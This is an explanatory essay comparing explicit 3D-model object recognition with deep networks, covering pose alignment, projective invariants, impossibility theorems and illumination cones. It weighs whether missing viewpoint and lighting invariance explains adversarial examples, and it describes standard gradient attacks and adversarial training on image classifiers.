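# Viewpoint and lighting invariance in explicit 3D models and deep networks, and what it explains about adversarial examples

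## What are invariance, explicit 3D models and adversarial examples?

Object recognition is the task of identifying the object in an image. For about four decades from the 1960s, computer vision researchers mostly approached it with explicit 3D models, which are stored descriptions of an object's 3D shape from which a program can compute how the object will look in any position. Most recognition systems today are instead deep networks, programs whose many adjustable numbers (weights) are set by training on labelled images. Deep networks can recognise far more kinds of object than the older systems could, but someone who knows a network's weights can usually make it give a wrong answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. One possible explanation is that networks lack the 3D models' built-in account of how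 viewpoint and lighting change an image. Judging that explanation requires distinguishing two properties, which a coffee mug can illustrate.

Photograph a white mug with its handle to the right. Turn it by 60 degrees and photograph it again. Turn it back, switch off the lamp on the left, switch on one on the right, and take a third picture. For the fourth image, take the first photograph and raise or lower each pixel by a step or two out of 255, in a pattern computed for one particular network. The second and third images differ a lot from the first across the whole of the mug, and a decent network may well label both correctly. The fourth looks the same as the first, and the network may call it an ostrich. (The ostrich is a real case, described below.)

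### How a mug becomes an image

The mug's shape, its surface, its pose (position and orientation relative to the camera), the lighting and the camera together fix the pixel values. The geometry goes in two steps. Take a point p on the mug, in coordinates attached to the mug itself. The pose rotates and shifts it into the camera's coordinates:

(X, Y, Z) = R p + t

where R is a rotation and t a displacement. A simple camera then divides by depth, so that the point lands at u = F·X/Z and v = F·Y/Z, with F the focal length. The division by Z is why the far rim of the mug looks smaller than the near one. Anyone who has the shape, the pose and the focal length can compute where every visible point will appear.

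Predicting brightness takes more information. On a matte surface, brightness is roughly the surface's reflectance times the strength of the light times the cosine of the angle between the light's direction and the surface normal (the direction the surface faces). Gloss, cast shadows, a second lamp and light bouncing between surfaces all add further terms. Mundy, in *Object Recognition in the Geometric Era*, a retrospective on the 3D-model tradition, lists these complications among the things that early research on plain polyhedral blocks avoided. He also describes how lighting can hide an edge. Where two flat matte faces meet, a lamp shining along the average of their two normals strikes both at the same angle, so they look equally bright and the edge between them vanishes from the image, even though the object hasn't changed.

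### Invariance, orbits and equivariance

Pose and lighting are nuisance variables: they change the image but not the object's identity. A classifier f is invariant to a family of transformations if

f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g in the family,

where x is an image and gx is the transformed image. The set of all the versions gx is the orbit of x. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, work with about the simplest orbit there is. They take a row of d numbers and slide it along, with whatever falls off one end coming back at the other, which gives at most d different versions. Rotating and shifting a flat picture gives a richer orbit, with three numbers (one angle and two displacements) to pick out each member.

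Viewpoint is harder to handle because g acts on the mug, not on the photograph. One photograph does not contain the far side of the mug, so no rule that works on pixels alone can produce the view from behind. Viewpoint and lighting invariance requires f to give the same label to every image that some pose and lighting could produce from the same object. No f can fully meet this requirement and still distinguish mugs from beakers, because a mug seen from the side opposite its handle can look exactly like a beaker. The orbits of the two objects then share an image, and f can give that image only one label.

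Equivariance is a weaker requirement than invariance. It allows the classifier's internal description to change with the input, provided it changes predictably. The standard illustration comes from capsule networks, a design by Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers in which small groups of neurons represent parts of objects. *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) describes a version in which each capsule has a 4×4 matrix M that can learn to encode the part's pose relative to the viewer. Suppose M is the pose of a mug's handle, and W is a learned matrix for where a mug sits relative to its handle. The product MW then predicts the mug's pose. If the photographer walks round the table, the handle's pose becomes GM for some matrix G, but W does not change, so the prediction becomes (GM)W = G(MW). The predicted pose has been transformed by the same G as the handle's. Predictions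 from the handle, the rim and the base all change in this way, so if they agreed before, they still agree, and the network uses that agreement as evidence for a mug. The paper notes that a change of viewpoint has a complicated effect on pixels but a linear effect on pose matrices.

### Pixel robustness is a different condition

Pixel robustness looks similar on paper:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ of size at most ε.

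Here δ is a list of changes, one per pixel, and ε is the bound on their size. Researchers mostly measure size in one of two ways. The l2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 image changes by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the l-infinity size is 0.01 and the l2 size is 0.28.

Both conditions require the label to stay constant on a set of images, but the sets are very different. An orbit extends far across the space of images but has few dimensions, six for the pose of a rigid object plus a handful for a simple lamp. The ball of radius ε around x is tiny but extends in every pixel dimension, about 150,000 of them for a small colour photograph. Hardly any images in the ball show the mug in another pose or under another lamp, and hardly any of those views lie in the ball. *Intriguing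 properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, drew this contrast. It notes that different views of one object are relatively far apart in pixel space, and that researchers hoped networks would generalise across such distances. Researchers took for granted that networks would generalise very close to a training image, but the paper found failures there.

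Invariance and adversarial robustness do not imply each other, as a toy problem from Singla and colleagues shows. It has two classes with one image each: a single pixel of value 1 on a background of zeros, and a single pixel of value −1 on the same background. One classifier sums all the pixels and reports the sign. Moving the dot doesn't change the sum, so this classifier is perfectly shift-invariant. But the sum for the first image is only 1, so if the image has 784 pixels, lowering every pixel by slightly more than 1/784, or about 0.0013, flips the answer. The l2 size of that change is about 0.036. Another classifier uses only the pixel where the dot sits. Flipping its answer takes an l2 change of 1, about 28 times as large, but if the dot moves by one pixel, its input is zero and it gives no answer.

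The margin is the gap between the two classes, and half of it is the smallest change that can flip a label. The margin is 2 for the classifier that reads one pixel and 2/√d for the one that adds up all d pixels. Singla and colleagues prove that no linear classifier invariant to all shifts can have a larger margin than 2/√d on this problem. Deep networks are not linear classifiers, so the example shows only what is possible in principle. Still, it means that evidence of missing invariance is not, by itself, evidence about robustness to pixel changes.

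### How an attack finds the bad direction

Random noise is a poor way to fool a network. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on pixels that run from 0 to 1) made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes designed to fool the classifier brought its accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of only about 0.06. The direction of a change matters more than its size, and an attacker can use the network's gradients to find an effective direction.

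Training relies on a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when a network with weights θ gives image x a label other than the correct one, y. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts θ to bring the loss down. An attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts x to push the loss up. The cheapest way of doing so is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

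x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel's value increases. Taking the sign keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient then moves by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss, so the l-infinity norm of the change is ε.

A linear score shows why such small steps add up. If the score is w·x, with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score changes by 10.5, although no single pixel has changed noticeably. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, to change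 the label that GoogLeNet, a large network of the time, gave to a photograph. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a change that people can see but easily read through, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. They argued that near-linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial examples, an explanation that competes with any based on missing invariance.

One big step is crude. As Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the method's designers built it for speed and not to find the smallest change that works. The stronger version takes many small steps and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the permitted ball:

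xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π pulls the result back within the bound, which for an l-infinity bound means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Both methods are white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the classifier.

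Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest l2 change that produces a chosen label. With this method they made AlexNet, an early deep network, classify a set of correctly labelled photographs as "ostriches", with an average distortion of about 0.0065. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) drops the chosen label and measures a classifier's robustness at an image by the smallest change that alters its answer. The size of that change is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, so it is directly related to the margin.

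An ε-ball only approximates the set of images that look the same to a person. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that images separated by a small pixel distance look alike, but a slightly rotated image also looks alike and can be far from the original in pixel distance. They let the attacker search over rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image. Spatial robustness means keeping the correct label under the worst of these, so it is worst-case invariance over a limited part of an orbit. In their experiments, it was "largely orthogonal" to pixel robustness.

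### Adversarial training

The main defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which in practice is a run of PGD against the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. If the inner search found the worst case and the resulting loss were small everywhere, no change in S could fool the network. But PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst case, and the loss does not get that small. Against their strongest white-box attacks, their 2017 networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

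Goodfellow and colleagues distinguish adversarial training from ordinary data augmentation, which adds shifted or rotated copies of the training images. They say augmentation adds images that are likely to turn up in use, while adversarial training adds images that almost never would but that expose faults in the decision rule. The min-max method works with either kind. Engstrom and colleagues used it with rotations and shifts instead of pixel changes, training on the worst of ten random ones each time. "Robust" therefore always means robust over a particular set S, and for viewpoint and lighting S would have to contain other views of the object, which pixel-based training never supplies.

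Researchers are still studying adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines the phenomenon much as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013, and as its title suggests, the problem persists in most convolutional networks.

### Four propositions

The idea that adversarial examples come from missing invariance is really four propositions, and each needs its own evidence:

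1. Deep networks lack invariance to viewpoint and lighting.
2. Explicit 3D models have it.
3. The lack of it causes networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples.
4. Supplying it would remove the vulnerability.

Hinton and his co-workers have long complained that networks handle changes in viewpoint poorly. Their remedy is inverse graphics. *Effectiveness of the Recent Advances in Capsule Networks* (2022) explains that computer graphics turns a geometric description into an image, and the network should recover the description from the image. A convolutional net applies the same feature detectors at every place in the image. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sabour, Frosst and Hinton describe the "difficulty that convolutional nets have in generalizing to novel viewpoints" as an inefficiency that might one day end their dominance. They claim that these nets generalize inefficiently,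 which is weaker than claiming that they cannot generalize at all. Hinton later softened the criticism. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), he writes that convolutional networks do not appear to use the fixed geometric relation between part and whole, but adds that "appearances can be deceptive" and that they may well learn something similar. These arguments do not address lighting, which needs separate evidence.

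On explicit models, Mundy describes the aim of the field as finding models that predict an object's appearance under any viewpoint and any illumination. He lists invariance to viewpoint among the advantages of geometry, since the projection of a known shape can be computed. Programs used this either through alignment, which solves for the pose that fits the model to the image, or through numbers such as the cross ratio that do not depend on viewpoint. He calls descriptions recovered from edges "reasonably invariant" to lighting; the edge between two faces can vanish when both are equally lit. A program can also fail to recognise an object even when its model predicts images correctly, because it has to run the prediction backwards from imperfect measurements. Hinton similarly says that perception has to deal with uncertainties that graphics does not have.

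The causal proposition is the hardest to attribute to a particular source. *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey, comes close. It discusses poor generalisation to new viewpoints, a reliance on texture over shape, and adversarial examples in a single passage, and treats the last as corroborating evidence that networks do not process images as people do. This suggests that the three are symptoms of the same condition, but not that one causes another. Qin, Frosst and colleagues, in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, are more cautious, writing that adversarial examples "raise questions" about whether networks respond to the same visual features as humans. Yuille and Liu, in *Deep Nets* (2018), conclude that deep networks will need complementary approaches, but the reason they give is the combinatorial explosion of possible scenes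 in real-world vision. Singla and colleagues argue nearly the reverse of the causal proposition, at least for shifts, because they present invariance as one possible source of vulnerability.

The survey says only that capsule networks "have the potential" to address the problem. The nearest thing to a test is in Hinton and colleagues' 2018 paper. On photographs of toys from five classes, their capsule network lost much less accuracy than a convolutional network under one-step and iterated gradient-sign attacks. When the attack images came from a separate convolutional network, so that the attacker had no access to the capsule network's gradients, the capsule network did not do noticeably better than a convolutional one. Hinton and colleagues do not attribute the greater resistance to white-box attacks, which use the network's own gradients, to viewpoint. It would be hard to do so from this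 comparison, because the two networks also differed in how information passes between layers and in size (about 310,000 parameters against 4.2 million), and either difference might have made the attacks less effective.

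## How did explicit 3D models recognise an object from any viewpoint?

A program that stores an object's 3D shape can predict an image of it only when given the object's pose, which a photograph doesn't include. Most programs searched for the pose by guessing which parts of the image matched which parts of the model, then checking whether a single viewpoint could account for the whole match. Others measured properties of the image that stay the same from every viewpoint, so they didn't need the pose. Searching works for almost any rigid object but is slow. Looking up an object by its invariant properties is fast, but around 1990 three groups of researchers proved that no such property exists for 3D objects in general.

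### Solving for the pose

Roberts (1963), in *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*, established the approach using flat-faced blocks. As Mundy describes it, the program found edges in a photograph, fitted straight lines to them and grouped the lines into likely corners and faces. It had a small library of solid shapes that it could combine into larger ones. To test whether a solid matched, it solved for the camera position that would make the solid project onto those lines. This produced a 3D description of the scene, which the program could redraw from a different side. The method required only a complete description of each model's 3D structure.

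Most scenes don't give the clean outlines that plain blocks on a plain background do. By the late 1970s, many researchers had stopped expecting a program to extract whole outlines before using a model of the object. Instead, they used the model to organise fragments of outline. Lowe (1987), in *Three-Dimensional Object Recognition from Single Two-Dimensional Images*, described a program of this kind called SCERPO. Its models were sets of 3D line segments, each stored with the directions from which it is visible. The method depended on what Lowe called the viewpoint consistency constraint, under which the positions of all the model's features in the image "must be consistent with projection from a single viewpoint".

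Each matched point supplies two equations, one for its horizontal position in the image and one for its vertical position, so three matched points are enough to solve for the six numbers of the pose. The equations are not linear, because of the rotation and the division by depth, so SCERPO used Newton's method. It started from a rough pose, projected the model and measured how far each projected feature lay from its partner in the image. Let e be the list of these errors, h the list of six corrections to the pose, and J the table of rates at which each image position changes with each correction. For small corrections,

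J h = e

Solving for h gives a better pose, and a few repetitions are enough because the corrections shrink roughly tenfold each time. Lowe found that the starting orientation could be off by as much as 60 degrees. When there were more matches than unknowns, the program chose the pose with the smallest total squared error.

Once SCERPO had estimated a pose, it predicted where the model's other edges should appear and looked for them. It accepted a new match if the probability of such close agreement by chance was below 1%. If no match met that threshold, it took the best one. It then solved for the pose again using the new matches, and repeated the process until it found no more. Three edges are enough to fix the viewpoint, so each further match is a check on the estimated pose. In Lowe's examples, correct guesses typically ended with more than 20 matching segments, while wrong ones seldom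 found more than 7.

The first few matches had to come from somewhere. One of Lowe's photographs showed a jumbled bin of disposable razors, in which edge detection left about 300 line segments. Those can form about 4.5 million triples, before the program has paired any of them with the model. SCERPO therefore began with groups of segments that were unlikely to be accidents. It was no use looking for right angles, because a right angle on an object looks like one from very few viewpoints. But edges that lie on one line in space do so in nearly every image, and parallel edges usually stay close to parallel. Edges that meet also stay together. Lowe scored each such grouping by how easily chance could produce it. For two endpoints a distance r apart, on segments at least l long, the expected number of chance neighbours is

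N = 2πr² / l²

With segments 50 pixels long, a gap of 5 pixels gives N ≈ 0.06, so the two edges probably meet on the object. A gap of 25 pixels gives N ≈ 1.6, which is not evidence that they meet. SCERPO used these partly invariant features only to choose where to start, and used the fitted pose to determine whether the object was there.

### Alignment, step by step

*An Approach To Object Recognition (1986)* divided recognition into two stages, a method called alignment. The first stage finds the transformation that brings a stored model into line with the viewed object, and the second finds which model fits best. Huttenlocher and Ullman, in *Recognizing Rigid Objects by Aligning Them with an Image*, developed a version that needs only a few pairs of features to start. According to Mundy, it used three points.

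Their camera model was weak perspective. Instead of dividing each point's coordinates by its own depth, it flattens the object straight onto the image plane and shrinks the whole of it by one factor, as if every point were equally far away. This is a good approximation when the object is shallow compared with its distance from the camera. It leaves six unknowns (two angles of tilt, a rotation in the image plane, two shifts and the scale), and three image points supply six numbers. Alter (1992), in *3D Pose from 3 Corresponding Points under Weak-Perspective Projection*, sets out the procedure:

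1. Choose three model points and three image points, and assume that they correspond in a particular order.
2. Solve for the pose that puts the three model points on the three image points.
3. Use the pose to predict where the model's other points and edges will appear.
4. Look for them there. If they are missing, go back to the first step with another choice.

A wire cube with sides of length 1 shows how the second and third steps work. Take a corner O and the far ends, A and B, of two edges that meet there. The model distances are OA = 1, OB = 1 and AB = √2. Suppose the program has matched O, A and B to image points at (0, 0), (50, 0) and (0, 100), in pixels. In Alter's solution, the unknown scale s (pixels per unit of length) satisfies

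a s⁴ − 2b s² + c = 0

where a, b and c depend only on the distances between the three model points and between the three image points. Here a = 4, b = 25,000 and c = 100,000,000, so s is either 100 or 50. At 50 pixels per unit, the edge OB could never look longer than 50 pixels, and in the image it measures 100. So s = 100. (Alter proves that the larger root is always the true one.) OB must then be parallel to the image plane. OA is also 100 pixels long at this scale but looks only 50 long, so it must point out of the image plane at 60 degrees, since cos 60° = 0.5.

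The three points don't show whether OA slopes towards the camera or away from it, so there are two possible poses. One puts C, the far end of the cube's third edge from O, at (86.6, 0), and the other puts it at (−86.6, 0). The program checks both places, along with the predicted positions of the remaining corners and edges. If the cube is there and in plain view, the program will find nearly everything predicted by one of the poses. It is unlikely to do so for either pose if the three points came from a razor and two bits of background.

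Since the program doesn't know which points correspond, it may have to try them all. With m model points and n image points, the number of trials is

C(m,3) × C(n,3) × 3!

where C(m,3) is the number of ways to choose three points out of m, and the 3! counts the orders in which they can be paired. Ten model points and 100 image points give about 116 million trials for one model. Doubling the number of image points multiplies that by about eight. Alter notes that systems usually grouped the points beforehand, so that they only had to try triples from within a group. Mundy and Dan Thompson used a richer feature, a pair of corners with two line segments grouped around one of them, and by Mundy's count the search then grew with the square of the number of image features instead of the cube. Their program also replaced the one-by-one check with a vote. Every possible match votes for the pose it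 implies, and because the features of a real object all imply the same pose, their votes pile up in one place.

With weak perspective, the program does not need to know the focal length, and it has two poses to check instead of the four that full perspective can produce. But it cannot tell a small cube nearby from a large one far away.

Another way to save time is to compute the projections in advance. In the 1970s researchers began to store an object as an aspect graph, a network of its distinct views, linked where a small movement of the viewer turns one into another. The difficulty was the number of views, which can grow as fast as n⁹ for a solid with n flat faces seen in perspective. Curved surfaces are far worse. Mundy gives the example of a golf ball seen close up. As the viewer moves, every dimple hides and reveals parts of its neighbours, and each change counts as a new view, though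 none of these views helps anyone recognise the ball.

### Leaving the pose out

All these methods needed a detailed model of each object, which someone usually had to build by hand. By the end of the 1980s, many researchers wanted programs that could build a model from one or a few pictures, and geometry seemed to offer a way. If a number computed from the image stays the same from every viewpoint, a program can compute it once, store it, and use it to recognise the object later without solving for pose.

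Ordinary lengths won't do, since they shrink with distance and tilt. Under weak perspective, the ratio of two lengths along the same line does survive, because tilting shrinks both by the same factor. Under full perspective even that ratio changes, as the nearer part of the line looks longer. What survives is a ratio of ratios. For four points A, B, C and D in order along a line, the cross ratio is

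(AC × BD) / (BC × AD)

where AC is the distance from A to C, and so on. Put the points at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Then AC = 2, BD = 2, BC = 1 and AD = 3, and the cross ratio is 4/3.

If we view the line obliquely, so that a point at x appears at x/(x + 1), the four points move to 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. AB and BC were equal, but now AB is three times as long as BC. However, AC = 2/3, BD = 1/4, BC = 1/6 and AD = 3/4, so the cross ratio is (1/6)/(1/8), which is still 4/3.

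The reason is a cancellation. Under this map, the distance between the images of two points x and y is

x/(x + 1) − y/(y + 1) = (x − y) / ((x + 1)(y + 1))

so the new distance is the old one divided by a factor for each of its two ends. In the cross ratio each of the four points occurs once on the top and once on the bottom, and all the factors cancel. The same thing happens for any perspective view of a line. Both the sideways position and the depth of a point change steadily along the line, so dividing one by the other always gives a map of the form (px + q)/(rx + t), and the difference between two such values splits up in the same way.

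Flat shapes also have invariants of this kind. Mundy mentions one computed from five points or five lines in a plane. In *Invariance*, Forsyth, Mundy and colleagues (1990) fitted conics (ellipses and related curves) to the outlines of flat curved objects. Their method gives the same result whether the fitting comes before or after projection, so the numbers computed from the fitted curves do not depend on the camera's position.

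A program can use such numbers to index a library of models. For example, a flat bar with marks at 0, 1, 2 and 3 has a cross ratio of 4/3, and one with marks at 0, 1, 2 and 4 has a cross ratio of 3/2. The program files each bar under its value. Given a photograph of a bar at an unknown slant, it measures the four marks, gets about 1.33 and retrieves the first bar. Real measurements are noisy, so it has to check neighbouring values too. A 1991 conference paper by Rothwell and colleagues, listed in VisionBib's bibliography *Invariance Papers*, has the phrase "Constant Time Library Indexing" in its title. Researchers hoped that a lookup would take no longer with a thousand models than with ten, whereas alignment has to try each model in turn.

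LEWIS and MORSE were two working systems of this kind. LEWIS recognised machine parts in cluttered images from groups of five lines and from cavities in an outline. A cavity is the dip between two points where a single straight line touches the outline, and those points stay in the same place on the shape when the viewpoint changes. MORSE handled surfaces of revolution, the shapes made on a lathe or a potter's wheel. It found the axis of symmetry in the image and computed invariants from the cavities in the outline.

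The programs no longer searched over poses, but they still had to search over features. A value computed from five lines is meaningful only if all five belong to the same object, and an image with 100 lines has about 75 million sets of five. Mundy lists this grouping problem and a theorem as the two drawbacks that reduced the early enthusiasm.

### Why no general invariant exists

Burns, Weiss and Riseman (1993), in *View variation of point-set and line-segment features*, established that sets of points in space have no general invariants in a single view. This holds for any number of points and under full perspective, weak perspective or orthographic projection. Moses and Ullman proved a similar result in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes*. They credit independent proofs to Burns and colleagues and to Clemens and Jacobs, whose journal article on the subject is *Space and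 time bounds on indexing 3D models from 2D images* (1991).

Moses and Ullman consider any function f that takes an image of a set of points and returns a number. They show that if f is invariant to viewpoint for all possible objects, meaning that it gives the same number for every view of the same object, then it must give the same number for every image. Such a function is useless for recognition because it cannot tell any two objects apart.

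If two objects share a view, as the mug and the beaker do when the handle is out of sight, f must give the same value to every view of both. So to prove that f gives the same value to every view of every object, it is enough to connect any two objects by a chain in which each neighbouring pair shares a view.

An object with points a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ can be turned into one with points b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ by replacing one point at a time. Replacing a₁ with b₁ gives a new object that differs from the old one only in that point. Viewed along the line from a₁ to b₁, the two points fall on the same spot in the image, so the objects look identical and f has the same value for both. The same argument applies to each of the other three replacements, viewed along the line between the old point and the new one. After all four, the first object has become the second and f has not changed. The argument also covers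 objects with different numbers of points, because two points look like one when viewed exactly in line.

Moses and Ullman show that this result holds even if a system is allowed to fail at a few unusual viewpoints. They let f give arbitrary answers for some "bad" directions of view, and it still has to be constant, provided that each object's bad directions, together with those of all sufficiently similar objects, make up less than about 14% of the total. They also extend the main theorem to grey-level images, where the lighting varies as well as the viewpoint.

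The theorem doesn't apply to alignment, because alignment does not have to work for all possible objects. It compares the image with the models in its library, so its answer depends on what the library contains. The chain from a mug to a teapot passes through odd shapes that no library contains, so a program that stores only mugs and teapots need not treat them alike. Moses and Ullman call a scheme model-based if its recognition function depends in this way on the objects it has to recognise, whatever form the models take. They include a 1990 network by Poggio and Edelman that learned to recognise 3D objects. By the same definition, a modern deep network is model-based, since its weights come from its training images. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a network from being invariant to viewpoint on the objects it has learned.

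### Which objects escape, and what further views add

Restricting the objects to some class can also break the chain. If two flat shapes in the same plane differ in one point, the line between the point's old and new positions lies in that plane, so someone looking along it sees both shapes edge-on, as a line. The step fails if edge-on views are excluded, which is why flat shapes can have invariants. For solids with flat faces, the chain breaks because moving just one corner of a face that has four or more will usually bend the face, and the object then falls outside the class. Moving a single point on a surface of revolution likewise takes it outside its class, by spoiling the symmetry. Mundy says that many researchers thought there were enough such classes for the programme to continue despite the theorem.

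Moses and Ullman work out exactly what an invariant can capture for objects with mirror symmetry. If the plane of symmetry is at x = 0, the points come in pairs (x, y, z) and (−x, y, z). When the object is turned, scaled and projected straight onto the image, the horizontal distance between the two points in a pair becomes 2xk, where k depends on the turn and the scale and is the same for every pair. The ratio of one pair's horizontal separation to another's therefore does not change. In a perfectly symmetric face, one such ratio is the distance between the outer corners of the eyes divided by the width of the mouth. A function that is invariant for all symmetric objects can capture only these ratios, so it would give the same value for two symmetric faces with the same widths and entirely different profiles.

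Restricting the class to similar objects, such as faces, does not help either. Moses and Ullman show that if the class consists of every object within some distance of a prototype, the only invariant function is still a constant. Small changes to one point at a time never leave the class, so the same chain argument applies.

With a second picture of the object, a program that can work out which points correspond can reconstruct the 3D shape or compute invariants from the two views together. Huttenlocher and Lorigo, in *Recognizing Three-Dimensional Objects by Comparing Two-Dimensional Images*, give a test that doesn't need the correspondences. Any two directions of view have an axis at right angles to both, and under flat projection each point has the same coordinate along that axis in both pictures. So if both pictures show the same object, there must be a line in each such that projecting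 the points onto it gives the same pattern. They also show that if two pictures share such a pattern, some single 3D object could have produced both.

A program can predict a third view of an object from two stored ones. *Projective Structure from two Uncalibrated Images* describes a method that takes two fully matched views and a few points in a new image, and calculates where the object's other points should appear in that image. If they appear there, the program accepts the object as a match. Shashua (1994), in *Algebraic Functions For Recognition*, found an equation linking the positions of a point in three perspective views, so a program can make this prediction without first computing the camera's movement or the object's shape. Neither method needs an explicit 3D model, but both are still forms of alignment because they must match a few points before they can predict and check the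 rest.

A program can still index general objects from a single view if it stores all the images each model can produce instead of one value per model. Each model's images form a surface in the space of possible images, and according to *On the Space Requirements of Indexing 3D Models from 2D Perspective Images*, this surface is three-dimensional. Under simpler camera models, the surface splits into smaller pieces that a program can store separately, but under full perspective it doesn't. *The 3D Indexing Problem*, a review of the known algorithms, found that all of them either take time that grows almost in proportion to the number of models or need storage that grows faster than any polynomial. It speculated that practical systems would keep checking the models one by one, only faster.

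Explicit 3D models usually recognised objects from different viewpoints by searching over poses, because no general invariant descriptor was ever available. They therefore had viewpoint invariance only in a qualified sense. The classifier that sums all the pixels has a formula that guarantees the same answer after a shift, whatever the image contains. An alignment program gives the same answer from a new viewpoint only if it detects enough of the object's features in that view and its search finds a correct match among them.

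## How did explicit models deal with changes of lighting?

The models in an alignment program recorded where an object's edges lie in space and contained no information about light. The program relied on finding those edges in the image under any lighting. According to Mundy, few early researchers apart from Horn tried to explain image brightness, because they expected to recover outlines and internal boundaries without a theory of how surfaces reflect light. By the 1990s, other researchers were modelling brightness. They found that a few photographs of an object can be enough to predict how it looks under other lighting, but that a single photograph contains no useful information that is independent of the lighting.

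### Why edges, and when they vanish

In symbols, the brightness of a matte (or Lambertian) surface under one distant lamp is

I = ρ · max(0, n · s)

where ρ is the albedo, or reflectance, n is the surface normal, and s points towards the lamp and has a length equal to the lamp's strength. The max makes a surface that faces away from the lamp black.

Suppose a flat face has an albedo of 0.8, and a stripe painted on it has an albedo of 0.4. The surface normal is the same on both sides of the stripe's border, so the rest of the face is twice as bright as the stripe wherever the lamp is, as long as its light reaches the face. This is the best case for edges, because the border stays in the same place and keeps the same contrast ratio.

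An edge between two faces is less reliable, since it vanishes when the lamp is in the mean direction of their normals. Suppose two faces of a cube, both with an albedo of 0.8, have normals (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A lamp of strength 1 in the mean direction has s = (0.707, 0.707, 0), and both faces have a brightness of 0.8 × 0.707 = 0.57. If the lamp swings 20 degrees towards the first face, the values become 0.73 and 0.34, and the edge is obvious. Any lamp with n₁ · s = n₂ · s lights the two faces equally, and the vectors s that satisfy this equation form a plane. Painting one face darker changes which lamp directions hide the edge. With albedos of 0.8 and 0.4, the edge vanishes when the lamp is about 63 degrees from the first normal and 27 from the second.

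Mundy gives the vanishing edge as one reason why researchers stopped trying to extract whole outlines before using a model.

Smooth objects are harder still, because many of the edges a detector finds on them are shadow borders, which move when the light moves. *What Is the Set of Images of an Object* (Belhumeur and Kriegman, 1998) shows two photographs of one face, with the same expression and viewpoint, lit from directions less than 45 degrees apart. Only a small fraction of the detected edges appear in both. The paper also cites a finding that changing the lighting often alters a face image more than changing the person does. *Face Recognition* (Adini, Moses and Ullman, 1997) examines edge maps and other representations that people had hoped would be insensitive to lighting, such as brightness derivatives and the outputs of Gabor-like filters (which respond to stripes of a given width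 and direction).

### The illumination cone

Belhumeur and Kriegman took the other route and asked which images an object can produce if it stays still while the lights change. They treated an image with n pixels as a list x of n numbers. For a convex matte object under one distant lamp,

x = max(Bs, 0)

where B is a table with one row for each pixel, and each row is the albedo times the normal at the matching point on the object. With several lamps, the image is the sum of the images that each would produce alone.

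The set of all these images is a convex cone, which means that it contains every brighter or dimmer copy of its members (from turning all the lamps up or down) and the sum of any two (from switching on both sets of lamps at once). This holds for any object, even a glossy or dented one, because light from separate sources adds. Assuming that the object is matte and convex also gives a way to calculate the cone.

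The corner of a box, for example, has three visible faces at right angles, and each component of s lights one of them. Every possible image is therefore a mixture, in non-negative amounts, of three images, each with one face lit. These mixtures form the cone, which has three dimensions. Each face is either lit or dark, so there are eight patterns of shadow.

In general, the cone's dimension equals the number of distinct surface normals, m, and there can be up to m(m − 1) + 2 shadow patterns. For a curved object with 10,000 distinct normals in view, that is nearly 100 million. But when no pixel is in shadow, x = Bs, so every image is a weighted sum of the three columns of B. Three photographs under different lamps are then enough to compute all the others, even if the lamps' positions are unknown. To predict an image with shadows, a program takes a weighted sum of the three photographs and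 replaces negative values with zero.

Belhumeur and Kriegman tried this on a face, using six photographs with almost no shadows. The images they generated included some with a sharp shadow across the ridge of the nose and one lit from behind the head. Three photographs are not always enough, because if the visible surface curves round through every direction, no lamp away from the camera lights all of it. The method may then need as many as five.

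The photographs don't determine the object's true shape, because for any invertible 3×3 matrix A, the table BA with the lamp A⁻¹s gives the same image as B with s. A cone built this way models how one view responds to light, but it isn't an explicit 3D model because it can't predict how the object looks in another pose. Belhumeur and Kriegman left open whether some simple transformation would turn the cone for one pose into the cone for another.

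### Why nine images are nearly enough

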